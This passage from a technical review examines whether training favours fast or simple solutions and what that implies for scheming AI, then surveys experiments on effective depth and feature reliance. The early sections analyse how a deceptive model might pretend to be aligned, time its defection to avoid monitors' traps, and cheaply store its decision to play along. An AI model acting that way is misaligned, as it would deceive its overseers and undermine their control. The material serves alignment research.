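The difference matters most when a schemer loses no reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an account of how training selects among motivations, stresses that motives producing nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. If several motives earn exactly the same reward, some other influence must determine which one training favours, such as a preference for speed or simplicity, or the order in which the motives arose. The post also cautions that its model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it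 reflects on them.

### How large the costs and benefits might be

Carlsmith illustrates the extra computation that scheming requires with a network that has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps and must finish before work on the task can begin, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

To estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total. Leaving such a concept out of the goal would save no more than that. The saving should be far smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it. The model then needs only a pointer from its goal to a concept it already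 has. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an average pointer needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of the reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. He calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could be too small to matter. How much room a model has for intermediate reasoning, or how early training stops, could matter more than a saving of 0.1%.

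The comparison also depends on how steps are weighed against parameters. Carlsmith compares the two savings as percentages. Under Levin's score, his conclusion would reverse if the schemer's goal were even one bit shorter, because cutting 10,000 steps to 9,990 lowers log₂ t by only about 0.0014. Neither weighting comes from measurements of gradient descent. If the extra reasoning matters only because it lowers reward, the comparison depends on how much ten more steps or 50 more parameters would improve performance, which varies by task.

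Ten steps may also be too few. Carlsmith finds it plausible that a capable model would easily notice the advantages of scheming, but thinks recognising a safe moment to act could be much harder. He compares it to deciding when to steal in a surveillance state where the police control much of what one sees and regularly set traps. The model must check carefully enough to avoid being caught or missing its chance, but too much checking makes it worse at its task. Active sabotage would take even more effort than only pretending to be loyal. All of this takes less effort if the model is much more capable than the people and systems monitoring it.

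### The lookup-table objection

A strong enough penalty on running time selects a program that memorises its training examples, because looking up an answer is usually faster than working it out. Such a program may be free of scheming, but it is useless on new inputs.

Less extreme shortcuts can fail in the same way. Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box. If nearly all collisions in training are between neighbours, the fastest program checks only neighbouring pairs. With 100 spheres and six neighbours each, it checks 300 pairs instead of 4,950. It fails when the spheres mix and ones that started far apart begin to collide. A simplicity bias would favour the general rule of checking every pair, which is shorter because it makes no exceptions.

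The usual reply is to combine speed with simplicity. Levin's score does this by penalising a program's length as well as its running time. A lookup table that stores a million one-bit answers needs about a million bits, so a 1,000-bit program would score better unless it took around 2^999,000 steps. Circuit size also penalises a table, since each stored answer requires gates. A limit on circuit depth penalises it less, because selecting one entry from a million takes only about 20 levels of two-way choices. A commenter pointed out that a very simple function, such as copying the last bit, would still need fewer levels than the table. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks are unlikely to be that shallow.

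But adding simplicity brings back the original difficulty, because the more weight length has, the more a schemer gains from a simple goal. Nobody knows whether any balance between speed and simplicity would rule out both tables and schemers. Colognese suggests testing for generalisation during training and rejecting models that fail. A commenter replied that this would mostly select tables with just enough extra entries to pass the test. More varied training data would help for the spheres, because a model that has seen distant collisions can't ignore them.

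A related worry is that a speed penalty would make models less capable. In double descent, test error rises as a model approaches the smallest size that can fit the training data, then falls as the model grows. Choosing the smallest model that fits would therefore put test error at its peak. Hubinger, who raises this problem, replies that these results concern total size, and that models of a given size perform about equally well across a wide range of depths. A penalty on depth might therefore reduce capability only slightly. He also points to the human brain, which has a great deal of memory but performs sequential steps slowly, as a sign that a speed-limited system can be highly capable.

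He is somewhat sceptical that a speed prior alone could solve safety problems, but thinks more speed bias would probably improve safety. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, which summarises another of his arguments, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that limiting computation would probably make models uncompetitive.

### When the fastest solution does its own search

A fast program might still find and run a slow or deceptive one. Hubinger (2019) uses this possibility in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* to argue that the answer to Christiano's question is no.

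Suppose a circuit has to solve many tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples". With enough tasks, storing a separate solution for each would take too many gates. The smallest circuit might instead contain a learning algorithm, which uses the examples to find a classifier and then runs it. The fastest search will tend to find a classifier that is easy to reach, which is probably a simple program and may not be the fastest one. If a simple solution to one of the tasks is deceptive, the smallest circuit will behave deceptively on that task.

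The formal part of the argument joins all the tasks into one large task, whose starting situation can come from any of them. The smallest circuit for the collection is then also the smallest circuit for the joint task, so there is at least one task whose smallest solution is deceptive. The circuit as a whole isn't scheming, because it searches for a good solution each time, but nothing makes this internal search favor speed as the outer selection does.

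The conclusion depends on two assumptions, that the smallest circuit learns as it runs and that its learning sometimes produces something deceptive. A commenter observed that the proof doesn't use the first assumption, or even the meaning of "deceptive". It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks behaves deceptively on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit also behaves deceptively. The assumptions about learning serve to make that premise plausible.

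Another commenter doubted this. If speed is all that matters, a circuit could store the results of the search, identify the task, and go straight to a good solution. Hubinger replied that this stops working when the set of tasks is large enough. To find the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, for example, following the slope downhill is probably faster than consulting an enormous table of answers. The commenter agreed that a table would be slower but still expected good problem-specific rules to be faster than a general search.

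The disagreement is over how varied the tasks are. Some networks do learn while they run, such as the attention layer described earlier, which infers a linear rule from examples in its input. But that layer learns only a few numbers, which isn't evidence that networks search for whole programs with goals. As Hubinger later acknowledged, the problem also arises with simplicity, because the simplest search procedure need not use the same standard of simplicity as the process that selected it.

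### Stored conclusions and parallel reasoning

A schemer may not have to repeat its reasoning on every input. Once it has concluded that it should do well in training, it can store that conclusion and then needs only enough computation to look it up. Colognese adds that memory carried from one training episode to the next would weaken a speed bias further.

Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up parameters, as a goal does, so storing it replaces some of the speed penalty with a complexity penalty. He adds that training might directly strengthen the stored rule "do well in training" and discard the long-term goal that first produced it, leaving a model that no longer schemes. The result of checking for opportunities is harder to store because it changes with the situation. Developers can make these checks take more computation by testing for deception more often or less predictably.

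The schemer's reasoning could also run in parallel with the task. If the task needs 50 layers in sequence and the check for opportunities needs ten, a wide network can do both at once without adding depth. A bias towards small depth would then not penalise the schemer, but a bias towards small size still would. Carlsmith's ten steps in 10,000 count as lost computation only if the task's own steps can't run at the same time.

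### Whether these priors describe neural networks

Speed and simplicity arguments usually treat training as a choice among finished models by their properties, but the path of training may matter more. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) separates two ways deception could arise. In one, a strong preference for simple objectives leads training to a deceptive model, and the post argues that a well-tuned speed prior could largely prevent this. In the other, a model acquires a misaligned goal early and starts to protect it once it understands its situation. A speed preference that acts on the finished model might then come too late to prevent the deception.

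A deeper objection is that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a fixed network rather than comparing programs. Commenters on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that program-based priors are almost always a poor guide to large random networks, and that the prior over functions matters most. Mingard and colleagues estimated that prior by sampling. Training may be unable to reach a fast program that random networks almost never compute, however good its Levin score.

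Program length also depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the choice of language does not affect the average complexity per symbol of an ever-longer sequence, but that for any particular sequence, two universal machines can give complexities that differ by any amount. The 115-bit program's one-point lead could therefore disappear in another language. Sterkenburg also questions whether Solomonoff's method succeeds in theory because it prefers short programs. The theoretical guarantee of success comes from giving some weight to every computable hypothesis, and many different choices of weights provide it. He criticizes the universal prior, but Levin's score measures length in the same way.

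The sampling experiments by Mingard and colleagues lend some support to program-based priors, because they suggest that program length can be informative even though training never measures it. The experiments support a simplicity bias, but they don't provide evidence about running time.

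## Testing whether trained networks prefer fewer steps

A transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so in Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 64 layers, a chain of dependent steps in a single pass can be at most 64 layers long. Longer chains require written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, in which each token the model outputs becomes part of its input. Writing 100 tokens therefore allows a chain of up to 6,400 layers, although only the chosen token carries information from the last layer back to the first.

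This limit is a restriction bias. It rules out functions that need too many serial steps, but it doesn't favour a function that needs 5 layers over one that needs 50. The training loss doesn't include a penalty for the number of layers a function needs either. A speed bias would have to be a preference for functions that need fewer steps, among those within the limit. Researchers usually look for one by measuring effective depth.

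### Three ways to measure effective depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, identify the layer at which a classifier's classes become separable. At each layer, they average the internal representations of the training examples in each class, then assign every example to the class with the nearest average. They define effective depth as the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the training examples.

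Another method is to skip a layer and see what changes. In a transformer, layer l adds an update to a running vector h, called the residual stream, so that hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + gₗ(hₗ). To skip layer s, one leaves out its update. The effect on a later layer l is

‖(update of l) − (update of l with s skipped)‖ / ‖update of l‖.

If this is close to zero, layer l didn't depend on what layer s computed. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, average such effects into an importance eₗ for each layer and combine them into a depth score,

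d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ.

With four layers of importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. With four equally important layers, it is 2.5.

The remaining method reads predictions from middle layers. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the later layers. The tuned lens first applies a linear correction, trained separately for each layer. If the intermediate prediction already matches the final one, the later layers have little left to change.

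All three methods describe a network, not the function it computes. Galanti and colleagues point out that two networks with different effective depths can compute the same function.

### Image classifiers

Galanti and colleagues proposed a minimal-depth hypothesis: once a network has enough layers for a data set, adding more layers barely changes its effective depth. They trained convolutional networks of various depths with SGD and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, in every network with at least eight hidden layers, the classes were almost perfectly separable from the eighth layer onwards. Effective depth also varied little with total depth on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images.

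The networks used more layers when the labels were harder to fit. A ten-layer network trained on MNIST had an effective depth of 5 with correct labels and 10 when 2% of the labels were random (with ε = 0.01). On CIFAR-10, the effective depth of a wider network rose only from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random (ε = 0.02). This complicates the lookup-table objection to speed priors, because these networks used more layers to memorise arbitrary labels.

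The experiment doesn't establish a bias towards low depth. Galanti and colleagues caution that the effective depth they observed isn't necessarily the lowest possible. They also didn't compare a shallow solution with a deeper one that fits equally well. Training pushes the network's outputs to separate the classes, and separation in the middle layers could be a by-product.

### Language models on easy and hard problems

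Csordás and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school problems from the GSM8K data set for most measurements. The size of each layer's update, relative to the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, and almost none on the processing of later tokens. But it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities of the next token without producing intermediate results for other layers to use.

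If a model solved multi-step problems by chaining results from layer to layer, harder problems should have higher depth scores. Csordás and colleagues tested 20 examples at each level of difficulty and found that the scores did not increase with the difficulty of problems from the MATH data set, or with the number of facts to be chained in MQuAKE questions. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

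Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to reasoning training. They compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Among other things, they measured the layer at which the updates switch from mostly cancelling the contents of the residual stream to mostly reinforcing them. The table gives this layer for HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K and AIME24 (contest mathematics), in that order.

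| Parameters | Total layers | Base model | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 / 16 / 16 | 17 / 16 / 17 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 16 / 11 / 16 | 16 / 16 / 16 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 27 / 30 / 30 | 26 / 30 / 30 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 43 / 46 / 46 | 42 / 42 / 46 |

Reasoning training never increased the depth by more than one layer, except for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The two larger base models used three more layers on mathematics than on HellaSwag, but no more on contest problems than on grade-school ones. Even this small increase depends on the measure, since the 32-billion-parameter base model had logit-lens depths of 60, 57 and 59 on the three data sets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The logit-lens measure gave the smallest reasoning model a depth of 1 on GSM8K, compared with 20 and 24 on the other two data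 sets.

Using difficult mathematics to test depth has another problem. A model that writes out its working can solve a harder problem by using more tokens, each of which may need no more serial computation than before. Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of reasoning training to this ability to reason over longer sequences. We would therefore expect a model that breaks problems into steps of similar size to use a constant depth per token, whether or not it has a speed bias.

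### Language models on single tokens

Models do use depth differently from one token to the next. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models and recorded the first layer at which the eventual prediction ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, that layer was around 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact that took three tokens to state, the tokens first ranked top at about layers 27, 20 and 12, in that order. Once the model had produced the first token, the others were easier to predict.

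These differences may not reflect how much computation each token needs. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked top at the first layer more than 75% of the time, though such tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced around 80% of these early predictions. If the early layers predict "the" regardless of context, they will be right whenever the answer is "the", so the measure will reflect how often the token occurs. Gupta and colleagues found a similar ordering when they recorded the last time each token rose to the top, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

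A better test varies the number of steps and requires the answer in a single token. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) did this with short stories that chain 2 to 10 family relationships, and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model must answer "daughter" when asked to complete the statement of how Elizabeth is related to Michael.

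In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers to the easier stories began to appear several layers earlier than answers to the harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The researchers also changed one relationship in a story and transplanted internal states between the two versions to find the layers at which information about that relationship reached the final token. Models generally used more layers to combine information for longer chains. Fine-tuning on the task made the pattern clearer, especially when the model didn't have to preserve its general language ability.

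This partly contradicts the earlier results, though the evidence from pretrained models is limited. An answer detected with the logit lens in the middle of a network may also be lost before the output. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-relationship stories at intermediate layers, but only 10% at its output. Curth and colleagues suspect that the drop was partly due to the prompt format, which differed from the one the model was trained to expect.

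### Do layers build on one another?

A network could also use many layers without performing many serial steps, if each layer made its own small correction independently. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much layers depend on each other. For a layer i followed by a layer j, the dependence is

gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h),

the difference that layer i's update makes to layer j's. For three or more layers, they subtract every effect that a smaller group can explain, which leaves only what the layers produce together. They then divide the size of this remainder by the size of the last layer's update.

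Dependence grew during pretraining in all seven models studied and for every group size from two to six. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of adjacent layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. It can exceed 1 because it isn't a share of the update. Removing the joint contribution of three layers multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 809, while removing a random vector of the same size only doubled it. The effect was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the corresponding factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

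Training therefore produces layers that depend on one another rather than a stack of independent corrections. This is compatible with the findings of Csordás and colleagues, because they saw little interaction mainly in the second half of the network, whereas the strongest dependence in the Pythia model that Kim and Lim mapped layer by layer was in the earlier part. Kim and Lim's result is evidence against a speed bias strong enough to keep computations shallow even when that increases the loss. It doesn't rule out a weaker bias, because nobody knows whether a less interdependent network would have predicted the text equally well.

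### Other reasons for unused layers

Normalisation alone can make later layers contribute less. It rescales each layer's input to a standard size, so at the start of training all the updates are about the same size, while the residual stream keeps growing. Suppose each update has length 1 and a random direction. After n updates, the stream is about √n long, so the tenth update changes it by about a third of its length and the hundredth by a tenth. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this.

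Training may also fail to reward deep computation, because language models have to predict everything in a text, including parts that no computation could determine, such as the numbers in an arithmetic question. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on mathematics problems, requiring some to predict both the questions and the answers, and others only the answers. In the few examples they examined, the models that predicted only the answers used more of their layers on them. All the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation, whereas a fine-tuned Llama mostly did not. Pretraining may have fixed how Llama uses its layers before it was trained on a task that needed depth.

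The task may also need only a few layers. If five layers are enough to separate handwritten digits, nothing in the task requires a network to use more. In these cases, low effective depth would appear even if training had no preference between short and long computations.

High effective depth can be equally misleading. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a regime called ensemble averaging, in which the loss falls as a power of depth because the errors of many layers average out. Every layer helps in this regime, but the network doesn't have to compute a long chain of dependent steps.

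### Why low rank doesn't mean few steps

Deep networks also tend towards low-rank solutions, where the outputs or internal representations vary along few independent directions. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported related evidence in nonlinear networks in 2021. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) show that depth can cause this tendency without weight decay. They study a stack of linear layers trained with cross-entropy loss, on top of features that training can adjust freely.

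The cause lies in how matrices multiply. Suppose each of n matrices has total size 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), spread equally over r aligned directions. Their product then has size

r^(−(n−1)/2).

With ten classes, neural collapse, the arrangement that spreads the classes as far apart in angle as possible, has rank 9. When five matrices are multiplied to produce it, their product has size 1/81, compared with 1/4 for a rank-2 solution. With 11 matrices, the rank-2 product is about 1,800 times as large as the rank-9 product. Larger outputs make the predictions more confident, which can lower the loss even though the classes are closer together in angle. In the limit of infinite depth, the best solution within a restricted set of solutions spaces the classes evenly around a circle, an arrangement called a softmax code.

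Greater width tends to have the opposite effect. Garrod and colleagues prove that wide, randomly initialised networks move towards neural collapse at the start of training. In their experiments on a 20-layer residual network with extra ReLU layers on top, adding more of these layers lowered the rank, while widening them generally raised it. Depth had a weaker effect on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Rank and the number of steps are different quantities, so the loss of rank in long chains of matrix multiplications doesn't imply a speed bias, even if it prevents them from carrying complicated functions. Copying 100 numbers unchanged has rank 100 and requires no computation. A calculation that repeatedly updates a single number can take 100 dependent steps while occupying one dimension. In the linear model, a single matrix could replace the whole stack, so no function needs more than one step. Training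 also leaves no layer idle, because gradient flow brings all the layers to the same relative strengths in each direction.

### A test in which length competes with depth

A decisive experiment would use data that the network could fit with either a solution that is short to describe but deep or one that is long but shallow. For example, the task could be to apply a fixed permutation of 16 symbols, a table that sends no two symbols to the same one, between one and eight times. Each of the 16 entries takes 4 bits, so the network could store one 64-bit table and apply it up to eight times in sequence. It could also store a separate table for each number of applications, 512 bits in all, and find the answer with a single lookup.

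If each lookup counts as one step, Levin's score is 64 + log₂ 8 = 67 for the deep solution and 512 for the shallow one. A network that preferred the shallow solution, with its eight tables, would therefore have a much stronger speed bias than Levin's score implies.

This simple version allows a shortcut. If the permutation moves all 16 symbols around a single cycle, a network can number the symbols by their place in the cycle, add the number of applications, and convert the result back to a symbol. This takes about three steps, however many times the permutation is applied, and needs only two tables and an adder. Using two unrelated permutations, A and B, removes the shortcut. The input then gives a starting symbol and a sequence of eight letters, such as ABBABAAB, and the network has to apply the permutations in that order. It can store tables for single letters, or for blocks of two, four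 or eight.

| Lookups in sequence | Distinct tables | Bits if the layers share weights | Bits if each layer stores its own tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 256 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The last column matters because an ordinary transformer can't reuse one layer's table in the next layer and has to store another copy. Eight lookups and four lookups therefore take the same storage, so a consistent preference for four would suggest that depth itself affects which solution the network learns. In a network that runs the same layers repeatedly, the solution with more steps always takes less storage, so the experiment would show how much extra storage the network uses to save steps.

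Accuracy alone does not show which solution a network has learned. A network that had memorised a table for each of the 256 letter sequences would fail on sequences held out of training. Replacing the internal state halfway through with the state from a different starting symbol could distinguish the other solutions. A network that works step by step should carry on from the new symbol.

The experiment must also separate speed bias from learning speed. Networks could end up with the shallow solution merely because training reaches it sooner. To check, one could teach some networks the eight-lookup solution by supervising the intermediate symbols, teach others the four-lookup solution, and then train both groups on the final answers alone. If the eight-lookup networks moved towards the four-lookup solution while the loss stayed equal, and the four-lookup networks kept theirs, that would be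 good evidence of a speed bias. If neither group changed, the solution a network uses would depend on its path of training.

### Shortcuts to automata

The closest existing experiments concern automata, machines that have a fixed number of possible states and update their state with each input. An automaton with 16 states can follow a symbol through a sequence of As and Bs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer can simulate any automaton on T inputs using a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer can treat each input as a map from old states to new ones and combine neighbouring maps in pairs, like the tree of gates that computes parity, instead of following the state through each input. For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough.

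Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained in the standard way converged to shortcuts on a wide variety of automata, and that these solutions were brittle. The experiments show that training can find shallow solutions, but not that it favors them over deep ones, because the transformers were shallow. When an input is longer than the number of layers, a network can't use one layer for each update, so an exact solution has to be a shortcut.

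In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) calculate the width, steps or layers that each alternative needs for a similar task, combining k reversible operations in order. A two-layer network needs a width that grows as 2^k, a recurrent network can use k steps, and a multilayer network can combine pairs in about log k layers. For eight operations, these are a width on the order of 256, eight steps or three layers. The researchers constructed the deeper solutions themselves, so these figures show which solutions are possible but not which ones training produces. The pairwise method also gives the test with A and B another shallow solution, which stores few tables but needs more parallel circuitry to combine them.

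None of these experiments settles whether training prefers fewer steps. Networks can learn shallow shortcuts, and some use more layers when a task requires it, but no experiment here tested a case where a network could learn either a deep or a shallow solution with equal loss and equal storage.

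## Testing which of several predictive features a network uses

When two features predict the label, a network can reach a low loss by using either. To find out which it uses, researchers train it on data where the features usually agree, then test it on examples where the features predict different labels.

### Reading reliance from the conflicting cases

Suppose a network has to tell squares from circles. In 95% of the training pictures, squares are red and circles are blue, and in the other 5% the colours are swapped. The ordinary test set has the same proportions.

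| What the network uses | Accuracy when colour and shape agree (%) | Accuracy when they conflict (%) | Ordinary test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mostly shape | 100 | 80 | 99 |
| Mostly colour | 100 | 20 | 96 |
| Colour only | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Ordinary test accuracy differs little between a network that uses only shape and one that uses only colour, because the two features rarely conflict. The gap is 5 points on the ordinary test and 100 points on the conflicting pictures. If the colours always matched the shapes, the two networks would score the same on the ordinary test. Accuracy on the agreeing pictures matters too, because a network that scores 50% on the conflicting pictures could be following each feature half the time or could have learned neither.

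The test also needs a control in which networks train on each feature alone, with the same number of examples. Without it, a network that cannot learn shape would appear to prefer colour.

Testing a network on inputs where two features conflict shows which feature prevails, but not whether the other one contributes. Suppose a network classifies pictures by the sign of a score, 0.6 × shape + 0.4 × colour, where each feature is 1 or −1. It follows shape in every conflict, as would a network that ignores colour. Shuffling the colours among the test pictures doesn't lower its accuracy either, but the size of its score falls from 1 to 0.2 whenever the new colour conflicts with the shape. Researchers therefore compare scores as well as accuracies. A feature that has no effect on the output may still be present in the hidden layers, as both features were in the digit-and-pixel experiment.

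### Simple features against reliable ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which the simplicity of each feature is precisely defined. Each input had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature was linear, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. The other 49 were "slab" features, along which the two classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four boundaries instead of one. A random rotation then mixed all the features.

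Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear feature alone. Shuffling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features left their predictions and the distribution of their scores essentially unchanged. The result was the same for a wide network given 249 slab features. Without the linear feature, networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so difficulty alone can't explain why they ignored the slabs when the linear feature was present.

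The researchers repeated the test with pictures that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. The network may still represent the vehicle it ignores. Vasudeva and colleagues found such a representation when they refitted the last layer on similar pictures.

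In another test, the linear feature was less reliable than the slab features, each of which still predicted the label perfectly. A tenth of the examples had a linear value too close to zero to reveal the label, so the best accuracy from this feature was 95%. Networks reached 94% to 95% test accuracy and again ignored the slabs. That accuracy alone would not have revealed that a perfect solution existed. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks must have fitted most of the ambiguous training examples in a way that didn't generalize. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

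Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can reach nearly zero test error on a related task while its weights on a three-band slab feature stay close to their random starting values. The proof covers only the first few training steps, which are large, so it doesn't rule out that these weights change later. Shah and colleagues could define simplicity exactly because they had constructed the features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such experiments had been limited to partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

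### How easily a network can extract a feature

A feature might be easy to use for reasons other than its number of boundaries. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which two of colour, shape and texture predicted the label equally well. After training, a linear classifier fitted to the hidden layers identified colour much more accurately than shape, and shape much more accurately than texture. The order was the same in networks with random weights. In some cases, training made the feature lower in this order harder to identify, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

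Another experiment tested how much less reliable an easy feature could be than a harder one before a network stopped favouring it. Half of a 32-bit input contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained one that required a parity-like calculation. The harder feature gave the correct label 90% of the time. A five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature was correct only 80% of the time, but used the harder one when the easy one was close to useless. Reading features from an untrained network is therefore a way to predict, with little computation, which one training will favour, although the evidence comes from small artificial data sets.

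*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how often it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. The inputs in its experiments contain a reliable "core" feature and a less reliable "shortcut". Scaling up the shortcut by a constant factor makes it more available without making it more predictive.

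Some reliance on the shortcut may be justified, because a feature that is right 85% of the time carries real information. The researchers therefore compare the network with a statistically optimal classifier. If a classifier follows both features when they agree, and follows the shortcut in a fraction q of the conflicts, its reliance by their measure is

2q − 1,

which runs from −1 for the core feature alone to 1 for the shortcut alone. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. For example, if the network follows the shortcut in 60% of conflicts and the optimal classifier does so in 30%, their reliances are 0.2 and −0.4, and the bias is 0.6.

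When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When a shortcut feature was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh activations than in linear networks. In images of a circle and a square of different sizes, an 18-layer residual network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably than the smaller object's.

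A neural tangent kernel calculation predicts that a two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ of 1.28 and 1.04, so amplifying the weaker feature by more than about 1.24 makes the network more sensitive to it. A feature with a predictivity of 0.6 needs a factor of about 5 to overtake the 0.9 feature. The result depends on several approximations and predicts which feature has more influence, but not by how much, so a network just past the threshold might show no noticeable bias. In this theory, a linear network has no such bias.

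Hermann and colleagues applied the same approach to photographs, training networks to classify birds as land or water species and varying how often the background matched the species. The more often it matched, the lower the accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings, and the drop was much larger than it would have been for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on these pictures. Because these changes target availability directly, they are better evidence that it affects which feature a network uses than the correlation between ease and preference alone.

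### How one feature can starve another

Cross-entropy loss couples the modes even in the kernel regime, so a feature learned early can stop the network from learning another.

For a label y of 1 or −1 and an output f, the two-class cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)). The strength of the training signal from this example is the size of the slope with respect to f,

1 / (1 + e^(yf)),

which is also the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. At the start, when f is 0, it is 0.5. Suppose the network then learns to use colour, and colour alone brings yf to 5. The signal falls to 0.0067, so the same example now teaches the network about shape 75 times more slowly. The signal never reaches zero, but the delay may outlast any practical training run.

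*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and attributes it to frequent features hindering the learning of rarer ones. One experiment altered photographs of cats and dogs so that their brightness revealed the class. A network trained on these photographs failed to learn details such as whiskers, which were still present but occurred less often.

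In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's response to j at the end of training. They prove that this happens in the kernel regime, with two classes and weight decay, when two features overlap and differ in strength.

They illustrate it with two interlocking groups of points in a plane. When a straight line can't separate the groups, a two-layer network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the groups slightly opens a narrow gap that a vertical line fits through, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and Adam didn't change this. Adam did bend the boundary in Vasudeva and colleagues' three-cluster problem, so that benefit isn't general.

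If starvation is the cause, preventing the training signal from fading should let the network learn the second feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, which discourages extreme confidence. Their networks classified images of digits as either below 5 or not. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images.

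| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1 | 23.7 |
| Cross-entropy with the output penalty | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

A network that used only colour would score 10% on the test, so the ordinary network relied mainly on colour. With the penalty, the network scored almost as high as one trained without colour.

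However, the penalty didn't make the network ignore colour. When the researchers removed the digits and kept the misleading colours, both networks scored 9.4%, close to the 10% expected from following colour. The ordinary network was almost certain of its answers on these images, while the penalised network was less confident, so the shape of a digit could outweigh its colour. The conflict test alone would not have shown that the penalised network still used colour. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, so the experiment is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than for performance on an unknown shift.

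### When more data changes the preferred feature

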